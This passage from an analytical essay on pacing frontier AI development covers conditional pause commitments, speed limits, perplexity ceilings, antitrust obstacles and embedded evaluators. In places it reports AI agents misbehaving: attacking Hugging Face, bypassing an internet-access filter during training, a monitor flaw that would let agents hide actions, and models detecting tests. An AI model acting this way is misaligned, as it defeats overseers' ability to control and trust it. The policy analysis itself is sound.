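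Developers and governments could also sign official messages cryptographically, by attaching a code that only the sender can produce but anyone can verify. A forger could then no longer imitate an official letter. But genuine leaks would also be unsigned, so a delegation that ignored every unsigned message would ignore whistleblowers too. It is safer to treat a missing signature as a reason to investigate before acting.

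A direct channel lets the target of a forgery ask the supposed culprit about it. Similarly, before the midterms, the senior Democrats on the congressional intelligence committees asked the heads of the intelligence agencies to be reachable by phone on election day so that they could immediately check any claim of foreign interference. The new US–China channel for AI incidents could also be used for such checks.

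A denial would achieve little, because a cheat would also deny the charge. An offer of evidence would help more. Suppose the developer that received the forged memo calls its rival, which offers to let an evaluator inspect its computing records. If an honest rival would make this offer 90 per cent of the time and a cheating one 30 per cent, the odds that the rival will pause rise from 3:2 to 9:2, a probability of 82 per cent, which is enough for the developer to pause after all.

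Negotiators should also know when AI has contributed to the advice they receive, though knowing may not protect them. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. Disclosure is more useful for tracing errors. If advisers record which model they used, who supplied it and what they asked it to do, a delegation can find out where a false claim came from and whether both sides are relying on the same company's model. The delegation can also ask a competitor's model the same question, although models trained on similar data may make the same mistake. Delegations could also limit the length of AI briefings and give people time to check every claim, since the AI systems in the experiments lost their lead over coached debaters once they had to write as briefly and slowly as people do.

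## Agreements between developers to limit the pace

Forged memos and rumours do the most damage when rivals have to guess each other's intentions. Developers can reduce this guesswork through conditional commitments, publicly promising to act in a stated way if others do the same or if a stated event occurs. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each proposed limits that all frontier developers would observe, and each slowed down somewhat on its own.

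### How a conditional promise works

Suppose five developers are considering whether to slow down. A and B would each do it if at least one other did, C if at least two others did, and D if at least three others did. E would not slow down at all. If they keep these conditions private, each waits for another to act and none slows down. If they publish them, the conditions become common knowledge. A, B, C and D can then see that slowing down together would satisfy all four of their conditions, and they do so without E.

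Small changes in the conditions can shrink the group. If D also required E to slow down, only A, B and C would do so, and if C then required three others to slow down, only A and B would. The promises also have to take effect at the same time. If four developers each promise to slow down only after the others have, none of them ever will. Many treaties avoid this problem by entering into force once a set number of states have ratified them.

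A conditional promise also reduces how much a developer has to trust its rivals. A developer that may speed up again as soon as a rival breaks its word risks losing only the time it takes to notice, so it needs less than the 62.5 per cent confidence required in the earlier example. But a developer that prefers to race whatever the others do can still sign and cheat. And a promise to slow down "if competitors adopt comparable standards" commits the signatories to little, because they can argue indefinitely about what is comparable.

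### Coordinated pausing

Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated pausing* (2023), from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, proposed a scheme in which a dangerous discovery at one company would stop work at all of them. It has five steps:

1. Developers or outside evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding security holes in software or helping to design biological weapons.
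2. When a model fails, its developer stops training it, stops developing and releasing similar models, restricts access to similar models already in use, and stops publishing related research.
3. The other developers learn of the failure and do the same with their own similar models.
4. The developer isolates the model, guards it against theft, works out why it failed and tries to make it safer.
5. Work resumes once the models meet agreed safety thresholds.

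This pause begins only when a test finds a danger, unlike the general moratorium that campaigners had demanded earlier that year. People who disagree about the level of danger can therefore accept the same promise, since those who expect the tests to find nothing also expect never to have to pause.

Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of a scheme in which developers pause together if a model fails an evaluation for dangerous capabilities. In the weakest, pausing is voluntary and only public pressure enforces it. In the second, developers sign a collective agreement to pause. In the third, they all hire the same auditor, whose contracts oblige them to pause if any developer's model fails. In the fourth, the law requires them to pause. Alaga and Schuett cite a survey of 51 experts in which 93 per cent agreed that a laboratory should pause if it detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities.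 The survey asked only about a laboratory's own discoveries, and it is harder to decide whether a laboratory should pause because of a competitor's discovery.

They don't specify how dangerous a result must be to count as a failure, or which models count as "similar". Both choices matter a great deal when one failure stops everyone. Suppose five developers have models with the same dangerous capability, and each test has a 70 per cent chance of detecting it. The chance that at least one test detects it is 1 − 0.3^5, or 99.8 per cent. But if the models are harmless and each test has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, the chance of an unnecessary industry-wide pause is 1 − 0.95^5, or 23 per cent. Requiring a second test before the other developers have to stop would prevent most unnecessary pauses, but would briefly delay necessary ones.

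Alaga and Schuett ask participants not to publish the weights of frontier models, because a developer may have to restrict access to models already in use. Most of China's leading developers would have to change how they do business to join on those terms.

### The cost of pausing alone

In February 2026, Anthropic removed its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The promise had been part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for developing more dangerous models. Under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The website *What's Happening Now* describes the new policy as a commitment to transparency and to matching rivals' safety efforts.

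The change makes sense for a company that expects its rivals to carry on. Suppose a developer is three weeks ahead of the next one and delays its new model by six weeks. Its rival releases an equally capable model after three weeks, so the world gains three weeks and the careful developer ends up three weeks behind. The delay may also leave chips idle. At $2 per chip per hour, idling 100,000 chips for six weeks costs about $200 million, so Alaga and Schuett relay the advice that developers should plan other work for the chips in advance.

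However, if every developer promised to pause only if well ahead, none would have to pause in a close race, when a pause is most needed. Even outside a close race, at most one developer can be well ahead. A promise to match rivals' efforts has a similar weakness, because companies could keep it while all doing very little. Neither promise gets a group of cautious developers out of a race. To do that, each company would have to say how much it would do if the others did as much.

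Amodei believes that one company can influence others without such a bargain, through what he calls a "race to the top". In his November essay, he says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) suspects that some applicants praise a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. Competition for staff can probably spread practices that a company would readily adopt to hire a good researcher, but it is less likely to persuade a rival to give up six weeks of a three-month lead.

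### Amodei's two essays

In the first essay, published in September, Amodei wanted to slow down because AI was increasingly speeding up its own development and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He thought a similar but more capable swarm might be able to take over the entire internet within six to 12 months with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Less severe incidents had happened at Anthropic and elsewhere, so he wanted every frontier developer to act as if its own agents had carried out the attack. The scheme proposed in *Coordinated pausing* would have obliged them to do so.

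Amodei had seen little point in the calls for a pause in 2023, because the models of that time could not deceive people or act on their own well enough for researchers to learn much about those dangers from them. Today's models can, so he thinks even an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps:

- Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators ongoing access close to an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its promises.
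- Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress".
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed itself only to the first step. Altman promised the same for OpenAI and said he agreed about pacing, and Musk wrote "Dario is right". Neither endorsed the whole plan, as Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out. Anthropic also told investors in its share prospectus that the call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines", as thezvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

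In the second essay, of 30 November, Amodei proposes a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. Under the speed limit, the most concrete of these, a developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days after it finished training a new model before using that model to help build the next one, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei compares this to a control rod, which absorbs neutrons in a nuclear reactor to keep the chain reaction under control.

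The comparison fits, because a wait has the largest effect when AI speeds up research the most. Suppose a developer needs 180 days to build its next model with the help of the previous one only. The table shows how long it needs if it can use the newest model, which makes the work either 1.5 or ten times as fast, once the wait is over:

| Waiting period | Newest model makes work 1.5 times as fast | Newest model makes work ten times as fast |
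|---|---|---|
| None | 120 days | 18 days |
| 14 days | 125 days | 31 days |
| 60 days | 140 days | 72 days |
| 90 days | 150 days | 99 days |

A 90-day wait would lengthen an ordinary development cycle by a quarter and an extremely automated one more than fivefold. A company could not produce more than about four generations a year, however capable the models became. The wait would also give people time to study each model before it influenced its successor.

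A developer could still try to get around such a rule by using an unfinished version of the new model before training officially ended, or by describing research that improves capabilities as safety work. A law would have to define when training ends and what counts as safety work, and somebody inside the company would have to check that the developer complied.

### OpenAI's proposal for a ceiling

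OpenAI wants to limit how capable models become, not how soon they can help with research. Its earlier *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) suggested that leading developers could agree to limit the growth of AI capability to a certain rate per year, backed by a new organisation.

The new proposal appeared in two parts. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), published on 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki suggested a shared measure of progress. Eight days later, Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which sets out two principles. The first is that superintelligence should be limited in how intelligent it becomes relative to people, though the limits could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. The second is that developers should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before they pass each of a series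 of capability thresholds.

OpenAI would focus the first threshold on whether people can monitor the models. Developers now rely heavily on a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes down before it answers. Other programs scan this reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Pachocki expects current methods of checking models to become less effective, partly because models increasingly detect when they are being tested. He proposes that developers commit not to cross a common limit until they reach a concrete milestone, such as a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. He thinks AI could produce an "avalanche" of fundamental advances in training as soon as 2027.

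| | Amodei's speed limit | OpenAI's ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| What it restricts | Use of a new model to build the next | How capable models may become |
| Measure | Days since training ended | Perplexity and other evaluations |
| When developers may go on | When the wait ends, unless an agency extends it | When they can show that their safeguards are good enough |
| Who would impose it | Congress | Developers, through common standards |
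| Proposed figure | 60 to 90 days | None |

The two limits would fail in different ways. Under a fixed wait, a developer may go ahead after 90 days even if nobody has learned to make the model safe, unless the agency steps in. A ceiling stays in place until the safety work succeeds, which would put developers under great pressure to declare that it had. Developers could also combine the two limits, with a wait for every new model and a ceiling that none may pass.

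PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that Pachocki named neither a first limit nor a date. OpenAI also writes that it would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that surrenders human control, and asks every frontier developer to say the same. Almost any developer could say this because it doesn't specify what would count as surrendering control, so it would commit them to much less than a numerical limit would.

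### What perplexity measures

A language model reads text in tokens and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Perplexity measures how well those probabilities fit the text that follows. Log-perplexity, also called cross-entropy loss, is the average negative natural logarithm of the probabilities the model gave to the actual tokens. Lower is better.

Suppose a text has three tokens, and a model gave them probabilities of 50, 25 and 80 per cent. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, and their average is 0.77. The perplexity is e^0.77, or about 2.2, so the model was on average about as uncertain as if it were choosing between 2.2 equally likely tokens. A better model that gave the same tokens 60, 40 and 90 per cent would have a log-perplexity of 0.51 and a perplexity of about 1.7.

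OpenAI tested its models on internal code that it had kept out of their training. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026). A model that scored about 0.76 began to solve open problems in mathematics. Pachocki expects more new abilities between 0.70 and 0.68 but does not know what they will be. If the scores use natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability that a model gave to the correct token (the geometric mean) rose from 37 per cent for GPT-3.5 to 47 per cent for the model at 0.76, and would be about 50 per cent in the range that worries him.

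These differences look small for such large changes in ability, which is part of the argument for watching them. Ordinary tests cover abilities that somebody thought to test, and the best models soon get nearly everything right. Perplexity doesn't require anyone to choose abilities to test in advance, and a developer can track it during training. A METR staff member who posts as Tenobrus, quoted by thezvi, prefers it to a limit on computing power, because much of the recent acceleration comes from using computing power more efficiently.

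### Why companies' scores are hard to compare

In the example, the model's total surprise on a three-token text was 2.30, the sum of the three logarithms. Suppose another company's model predicts the same text equally well, but its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, divides the text into four pieces. The second model's average surprise per token is then 0.58 instead of 0.77, so it looks much better although it is equally good. Even OpenAI's own series may contain this error, since the company changed its tokenizer after GPT-4.

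Companies can correct for this by dividing the total by the length of the text in bytes. Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division, suggests that developers may need to report scores in this form. Microsoft has already published a score of 0.819 for one of its base models, close to that of the model underlying OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The two scores are comparable because Microsoft, unlike other competitors, uses OpenAI's tokenizer and had access to its test data.

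Scores also depend on the choice of text. A model trained mostly on code will predict code better than a model trained mostly on novels, even if the second is more capable in general. Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies AI progress, has argued that recent models may do well on OpenAI's chart partly for this reason. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tested whether the choice of text matters for open-weight models, using web pages, code and miscellaneous texts. Scores on the different texts were strongly correlated, and the choice of text hardly changed his main result. That makes a common test more promising, provided that no developer can train on the test data.

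The most serious weakness is that perplexity reflects only pretraining. Later training can teach a model to reason step by step, which makes it far more capable without improving its perplexity. Thezvi points out that GPT-5.2 scored little better than GPT-4, which was almost three years older. A limit set at GPT-4's level in 2023 would therefore have permitted nearly all of OpenAI's progress up to late 2025.

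Ivanov estimated that a limit on perplexity would slow progress by about half at most, with an uncertainty range of a quarter to two thirds. Among 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, scores on Epoch AI's capability index rose by 6.9 points a year when he held perplexity constant, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open-weight models overall. He notes that the estimate may not apply to closed models. If a limit came into force, developers would also put more money into methods it didn't restrict.

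Developers could also cheat by making a strong model score badly so that it stays within the limit. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, but it would have infinite perplexity on any text containing that letter, because it gives the letter zero probability. A company could look for subtler ways to get a similar effect.

Pachocki acknowledges most of these problems. Mint's *Explained* adds that nobody knows the lowest score a perfect predictor could reach, because some of any text is unpredictable. Near that minimum, a tiny improvement could mean a large jump in ability. An agreement would therefore need to include tests besides perplexity, as OpenAI proposes, and to be stricter than the perplexity figures alone suggest.

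Ajeya Cotra of METR hopes that other companies will publish their scores too. Even if companies can't be compared with each other, each one's scores over time would show whether its progress was speeding up. Thezvi wants Anthropic to publish, but notes that because it has just sold shares to the public, securities law restricts what it may say until 14 December.

### What the companies did that autumn

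In September, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models to work on safety and security, a pause it said came "at a real competitive cost". It acted after an agent in a training run got past a filter on its internet access and consulted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The company complains that it has to make such decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards.

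Anthropic delayed the start of pretraining for its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment, and was not responding to a particular incident. It will wait longer if it is not satisfied by January, and it is holding back new frontier models from general release until it can detect misuse better. Freedom Bunker quotes Amodei as calling the delay "very substantial", given how close the leading developers are.

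Anthropic also adopted a shorter version of its proposed speed limit. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research that improves future models' capabilities, though it may use it for safety research.

Google released four frontier models in its Gemini 4 series between mid-October and 18 November. Google says the last, Gemini 4 Neon, ranks first on an index of coding agents. In September, Logan Kilpatrick of Google had said that the company was "seeing all these early signs of recursive self-improvement" (Freedom Bunker reports all of this). The releases show that two leading companies could hold back without a third following. They don't show that Google exploited the slowdown, because it must have started work on these models before its rivals slowed down. Hassabis had said in January that he thought he would advocate a pause if every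 competitor joined, but he has no reason to do so while others are free to carry on.

The delay did not visibly hurt Anthropic with investors. Parekh (2026) notes in *AI* that its shares rose by about 8 per cent in early trading on the day of the announcement. One morning's price is weak evidence against the fear that any slowdown would drive investors away from AI. Investors may also have considered a six-week delay unimportant.

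### Are the limits too weak?

The mathematician Olle Häggström compares AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he says the right response is to stop and likens Anthropic's offer to slowing down to 85. He assumes that six more generations of models will follow once full recursive self-improvement begins. The 14-day rule would then add at most 84 days to the whole process, while a 90-day rule would add up to 540 days, or nearly a year and a half.

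Anthropic calls the 14-day wait an experiment and a small first step, which is a fair answer to the charge that it misrepresented the rule. A company that waited 90 days alone might fall behind its competitors, but Anthropic could promise to wait 60 days if OpenAI and Google did the same. It would lose nothing if they refused, and everyone would learn from their answers whether competition had kept the wait so short.

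Thezvi criticizes the legislative plan for a different reason, arguing that its first two elements are too weak. Large laboratories already test their models before release, so merely requiring tests would change little. A company could also write a risk assessment that met every formal requirement and revealed nothing. He says Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with California's law but actually uses another.

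Amodei partly answers this objection in his plan. He wants federal law to be a floor that states may exceed in most areas, and he wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they obeyed the law. A developer with a worthless risk assessment could then lose in court, though only after the harm had happened. It is also harder to comply in form only with a waiting period than with a duty to assess risks, because a model either worked on its successor before day 60 or didn't.

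Thezvi would also like Amodei to say whether he would want an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined it. Such a pause would remove Amodei's worry about authoritarian states, but not his other reasons for opposing a pause. If those reasons would lead him to reject even a universal pause, rivals cannot count on him to join one, and they would be better off knowing that before they negotiate.

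### Do limits suit the companies already ahead?

Anthropic had already argued in June that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. A blog post, *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026), replied that a pause would be convenient for a company taking in billions of dollars, since its revenue would continue while its competitors stopped advancing. Scientific American noted that the call came days after Anthropic had filed confidentially for its share sale.

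The strength of the objection depends on the type of limit. A pause that stops every developer at once preserves the existing order. A ceiling on capability narrows the lead, because companies below it may keep improving until they reach it, while the leader has to wait for them. A waiting period also slows the leader more than its rivals if it leads because its AI does more of the research. In the table above, a 90-day wait adds 81 days to the cycle of a developer whose newest model works ten times as fast, but only 30 days to that of a developer whose model works 1.5 times as fast. Incumbents would keep their customers and data centres under any of these rules, but a ceiling or a waiting period would not protect their technical lead.

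Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video start-up Argil, fears that companies with large legal departments will write the rules and then shut out competitors. According to Freedom Bunker, he adds that Amodei devotes pages to aligning AI but none to aligning the officials who would control it. Lawmakers could partly address this objection by capping how often the agency may extend a wait and letting developers challenge each extension in court. However, a developer could also use the courts to win the release of a dangerous model.

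### Why antitrust law stands in the way

An agreement between competitors to slow down can be illegal even if they all want to prevent a disaster. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. American courts usually condemn a plain agreement between competitors to produce less without considering whether it was well meant. A company can face fines of $100 million or more, its managers can go to prison, and customers can sue for three times their losses.

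Under American antitrust law, safety is not a defence for an agreement to restrict competition. In the 1970s an American association of engineers forbade its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap work would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in 1978, holding that an industry that considers competition harmful must take its case to Congress. A court would probably rule the same way on an agreement between AI developers to delay their next models.

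Developers may still do several useful things without permission. Each can decide alone to slow down, as OpenAI and Anthropic did. They can jointly ask the government for a law, which the courts protect as a form of petition. They can also develop technical standards together, as long as they don't use them to shut out competitors. Conditional commitments, such as "we will delay our model if you delay yours", are riskier. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission settled a case against Valassis, a publisher of advertising inserts, whose chief executive had used a conference call with investors to tell a rival on what terms his company would end a price war. That offer was about prices, but it had the same conditional form.

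In September Amodei acknowledged that some of the most useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. For agreements on standards and on the rate of progress, that support would have to include a waiver giving legal protection to companies that agree on specified safety limits. A letter from the Justice Department would not be enough, because it would not stop customers or individual states from suing. Congress could pass an exemption. The president might also be able to use the Defense Production Act of 1950, which protects companies that join government-sponsored voluntary agreements for national defence. The government used the act in 2020 to let competitors coordinate supplies of medical equipment.

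The case against an antitrust waiver is that developers can profit from slower progress. Suppose each new model costs $10 billion to develop and then brings in $3 billion a month until a better one replaces it. If competition forces a developer to replace its model every six months, it earns a profit of $8 billion per model, or $1.3 billion a month. If all developers agree to wait nine months, each earns $17 billion per model, or $1.9 billion a month. They would gain from the agreement even if AI were perfectly safe, and their customers would wait longer for better models.

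Companies have used such agreements to hold back technology that the public needed. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the large American carmakers, who later settled, of conspiring to delay equipment that would reduce air pollution. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Developers allowed to meet to discuss when to train their next models could likewise agree to spend less on safety or coordinate prices. Aidan Gomez of Cohere, who opposes an exemption, would be one of the competitors excluded from those meetings.

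These cases are a good argument against a broad waiver. A narrow waiver could list the permitted measures, such as a minimum wait before developers use a new model for research, and forbid any discussion of prices or customers. It could be open to every developer, expire after two years, and require a government official to attend the meetings. It would still carry some risk of collusion, which lawmakers would have to weigh against the risk of an unrestrained race.

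Developers could also avoid communicating directly. Alaga and Schuett suggest that a common auditor could receive each company's test results and notify the others when a model fails, which might remove some of the antitrust concerns, but not all of them, because courts have found competitors guilty of conspiring through a go-between. A law would avoid the problem, since companies that obey the same law have not made an agreement with each other. But laws take time, so Amodei wants companies to work on voluntary standards in parallel, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports.

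## Checking and enforcing what developers promise

If a developer promises to wait 60 days before it uses a new model for research, its rivals can rely on the promise only if they can find out whether it waited. The promise has to name an act that someone can observe, an independent person has to observe it, and that person's report has to reach the rivals. The developer also has to lose more than it gains by breaking the promise.

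A promise to "develop AI responsibly" can't be enforced, because no particular act would break it. A promise to wait 60 days is much easier to check, since a company's computing records show which model did which work and when. Whether a penalty deters a developer depends on the chance of discovery as well as the size of the penalty. If a developer would gain $400 million by breaking its promise, the penalty has to exceed $800 million when an observer has a 50 per cent chance of noticing, and $4 billion when the chance is 10 per cent.

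A developer that breaks a promise can face penalties other than a fine. Rivals can end their own restraint, researchers can resign and customers can leave, but they too have to hear about the breach first.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic

Until recently, companies could often veto what their outside evaluators wrote. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's text before publication, a condition METR (2026) disclosed at the top. In an earlier pilot, in February and March, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could not veto METR's report on the industry as a whole. But METR cautioned in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability".

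On 15 October Anthropic brought in METR as an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with access close to an employee's. Six METR employees received company computers, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. They may publish without Anthropic's approval, though Anthropic may remove certain kinds of information only, such as customer data, legally privileged material and some details of model architecture. METR may tell the public what kind of information was removed and whether it agrees with the removal, as UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports.

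After months of studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, METR published its results on 5 November. It concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the acceleration. Zvi summarises these findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. METR's willingness to contradict Anthropic publicly is important evidence of its independence.

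However, readers could not check most of METR's reasoning. For this study, Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public, a much wider right than the one announced in October. METR states in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

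That reason is hard to dismiss. Detailed evidence of how a company speeds up its research would help its rivals do the same, which would work against an agreement on pacing. But a rival may not need the details if the promise is simple enough. METR could answer "did the new model work on its successor before day 60?" with a yes or a no and keep the records to itself. Whether AI research is accelerating dangerously is much harder to answer in one word, especially since both METR's and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to interpret much of the evidence.

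Anthropic's other evaluators have weaker positions. SecureBio, a biosafety nonprofit, conducts narrow reviews and needs permission to publish them. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic wrote that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. Yet Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture directly for its evaluation, and the two have run a joint business group since December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Accenture earns about $70 billion a year, so it hardly depends on Anthropic, but a harsh report could still lose it a valuable partner. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

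### Evaluators inside OpenAI

OpenAI gave outsiders less freedom. Between 21 July and 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to test the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. Both worked under escort, on devices that never left the premises. They found several flaws, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitor. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public got a broad summary, and the evaluators could not disclose what OpenAI had removed from the summary. OpenAI said it had repaired all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but neither METR nor Redwood had verified the repairs. A rival could therefore learn that the monitor had been weak in July, but not whether it still was.

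On 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors. They are METR; Apollo Research, which studies whether models scheme against their developers; Transluce, which investigates how AI systems behave; and Goodfire, which analyses how models work internally. The table compares their terms with those at Anthropic.

| Evaluator | Company | What it examines | Main limit |
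|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Anthropic may redact some information |
| Accenture | Anthropic | How Anthropic builds and deploys models | Anthropic pays it and is its business partner |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | Narrow questions | Needs permission to publish |
| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in one large training run | Narrower than METR had proposed |
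| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models secretly resist control | Restricted conversations with staff |
| Transluce | OpenAI | OpenAI's own alignment tests | Cannot publish results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | Models' inner workings during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo's terms are the clearest example of a compromise. Six of its staff will work at OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask them to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo calls its right to explain the limits of its work essential. However, Apollo may publish what an OpenAI employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo may report the refusal.

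Altman promised in September that evaluators would have "employee-like access", and many safety researchers thought the arrangement fell far short of that. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees. If someone not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes both sides.

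The rule about conversations matters most when employees have bad news. An employee who knows that the company has broken a promise would have to tell an evaluator while the company listened. The three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October were closely involved in METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Zvi notes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI accused them of sharing information improperly during an outside safety collaboration. Fair or not, the accusation may discourage their former colleagues from speaking up. One of the three, Mikita Balesni, recalled asking in his last week why OpenAI was still haggling with auditors over access that Altman had already promised. He said nobody had a good answer. Companies do have a legitimate worry that evaluators could take secrets to a competitor.

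The biggest gap is that, as Zvi observes, none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. All of them study models or the tests and monitors applied to models. When OpenAI said in September that it had stopped training its most capable models, its rivals had to trust that this was true, and they would still have to under the new agreements.

### Does monitoring work without penalties?

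Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside large American banks. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that those supervisors are there because the law requires it and because large fines stand behind them. Without that, he argues, monitoring doesn't work. He expects AI companies' evaluators to resemble Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the books of the energy company Enron before it collapsed in 2001. Andersen had earned about $25 million from auditing Enron the year before and $27 million from other work for it. (Accenture began as Andersen's consulting arm, though it had separated before the scandal.)

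Karpf also asks who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. He predicts that an evaluator with the same skills who earned a fifth of that would eventually apply for a job at Anthropic, and that one who earned the full amount would be taking money from people invested in the company.

The sum is small for this industry. Six evaluators at $400,000 each would cost $2.4 million a year, and teams of that size at five developers would cost $12 million. Developers could pay it into a common fund run by a government agency, so that no evaluator's salary depended on pleasing a particular company. OpenAI's protocols also provide for conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which address evaluators becoming employees. But the common fund would need a law or the agreement of all the developers, which is close to Karpf's point.

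His claim that monitoring fails without state penalties is too strong for agreements to slow down. If developers slow down on condition that the others do, the penalty for a breach is that rivals speed up again, so evaluators need only the power to detect breaches and report them. This works for pacing because rivals care whether a competitor cheats. They care much less whether it protects the public from, say, a model that helps people make weapons, because its negligence does not put them behind. Someone else has to impose the penalty for breaking promises of that kind.

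Public authorities can use existing laws to enforce developers' promises. In mid-November California sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control" and blamed a culture that put growth before safety (ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*). These are allegations, but an evaluator's published findings could help a court test such claims. The Federal Trade Commission can also act against companies that deceive their customers, and it has often treated broken public promises about privacy as deception. It might do the same with promises about safety. Karpf cites its former chair, Lina Khan, who thinks the commission could be much more aggressive towards AI companies.

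Legal authority alone does not guarantee enforcement. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, government supervisors had 31 unresolved findings against it. The Federal Reserve later admitted that supervisors had not made the bank fix its problems quickly enough.

The writer SE Gyges, whom Karpf quotes, complains that METR is not meaningfully independent, that it has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it has. METR's public disagreement with Anthropic is some evidence against the first complaint, although people may still worry about the personal ties between METR's donors and the company. The third complaint is true, because Anthropic could end the arrangement at any time and only the embarrassment would deter it.

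Staffing is probably the most serious practical problem. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people cannot audit a frontier developer and will spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. John Strand, who owns another security firm, called Anthropic's arrangement the best news he had seen all week. Evaluators can use AI to read more, but it introduces errors. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack delegated much of their analysis to AI agents, and one investigator, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' results were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details (Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026)). Six people could check whether a company observed a waiting period, but they could not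 guarantee that nothing dangerous had happened anywhere in the company.

### The White House accord

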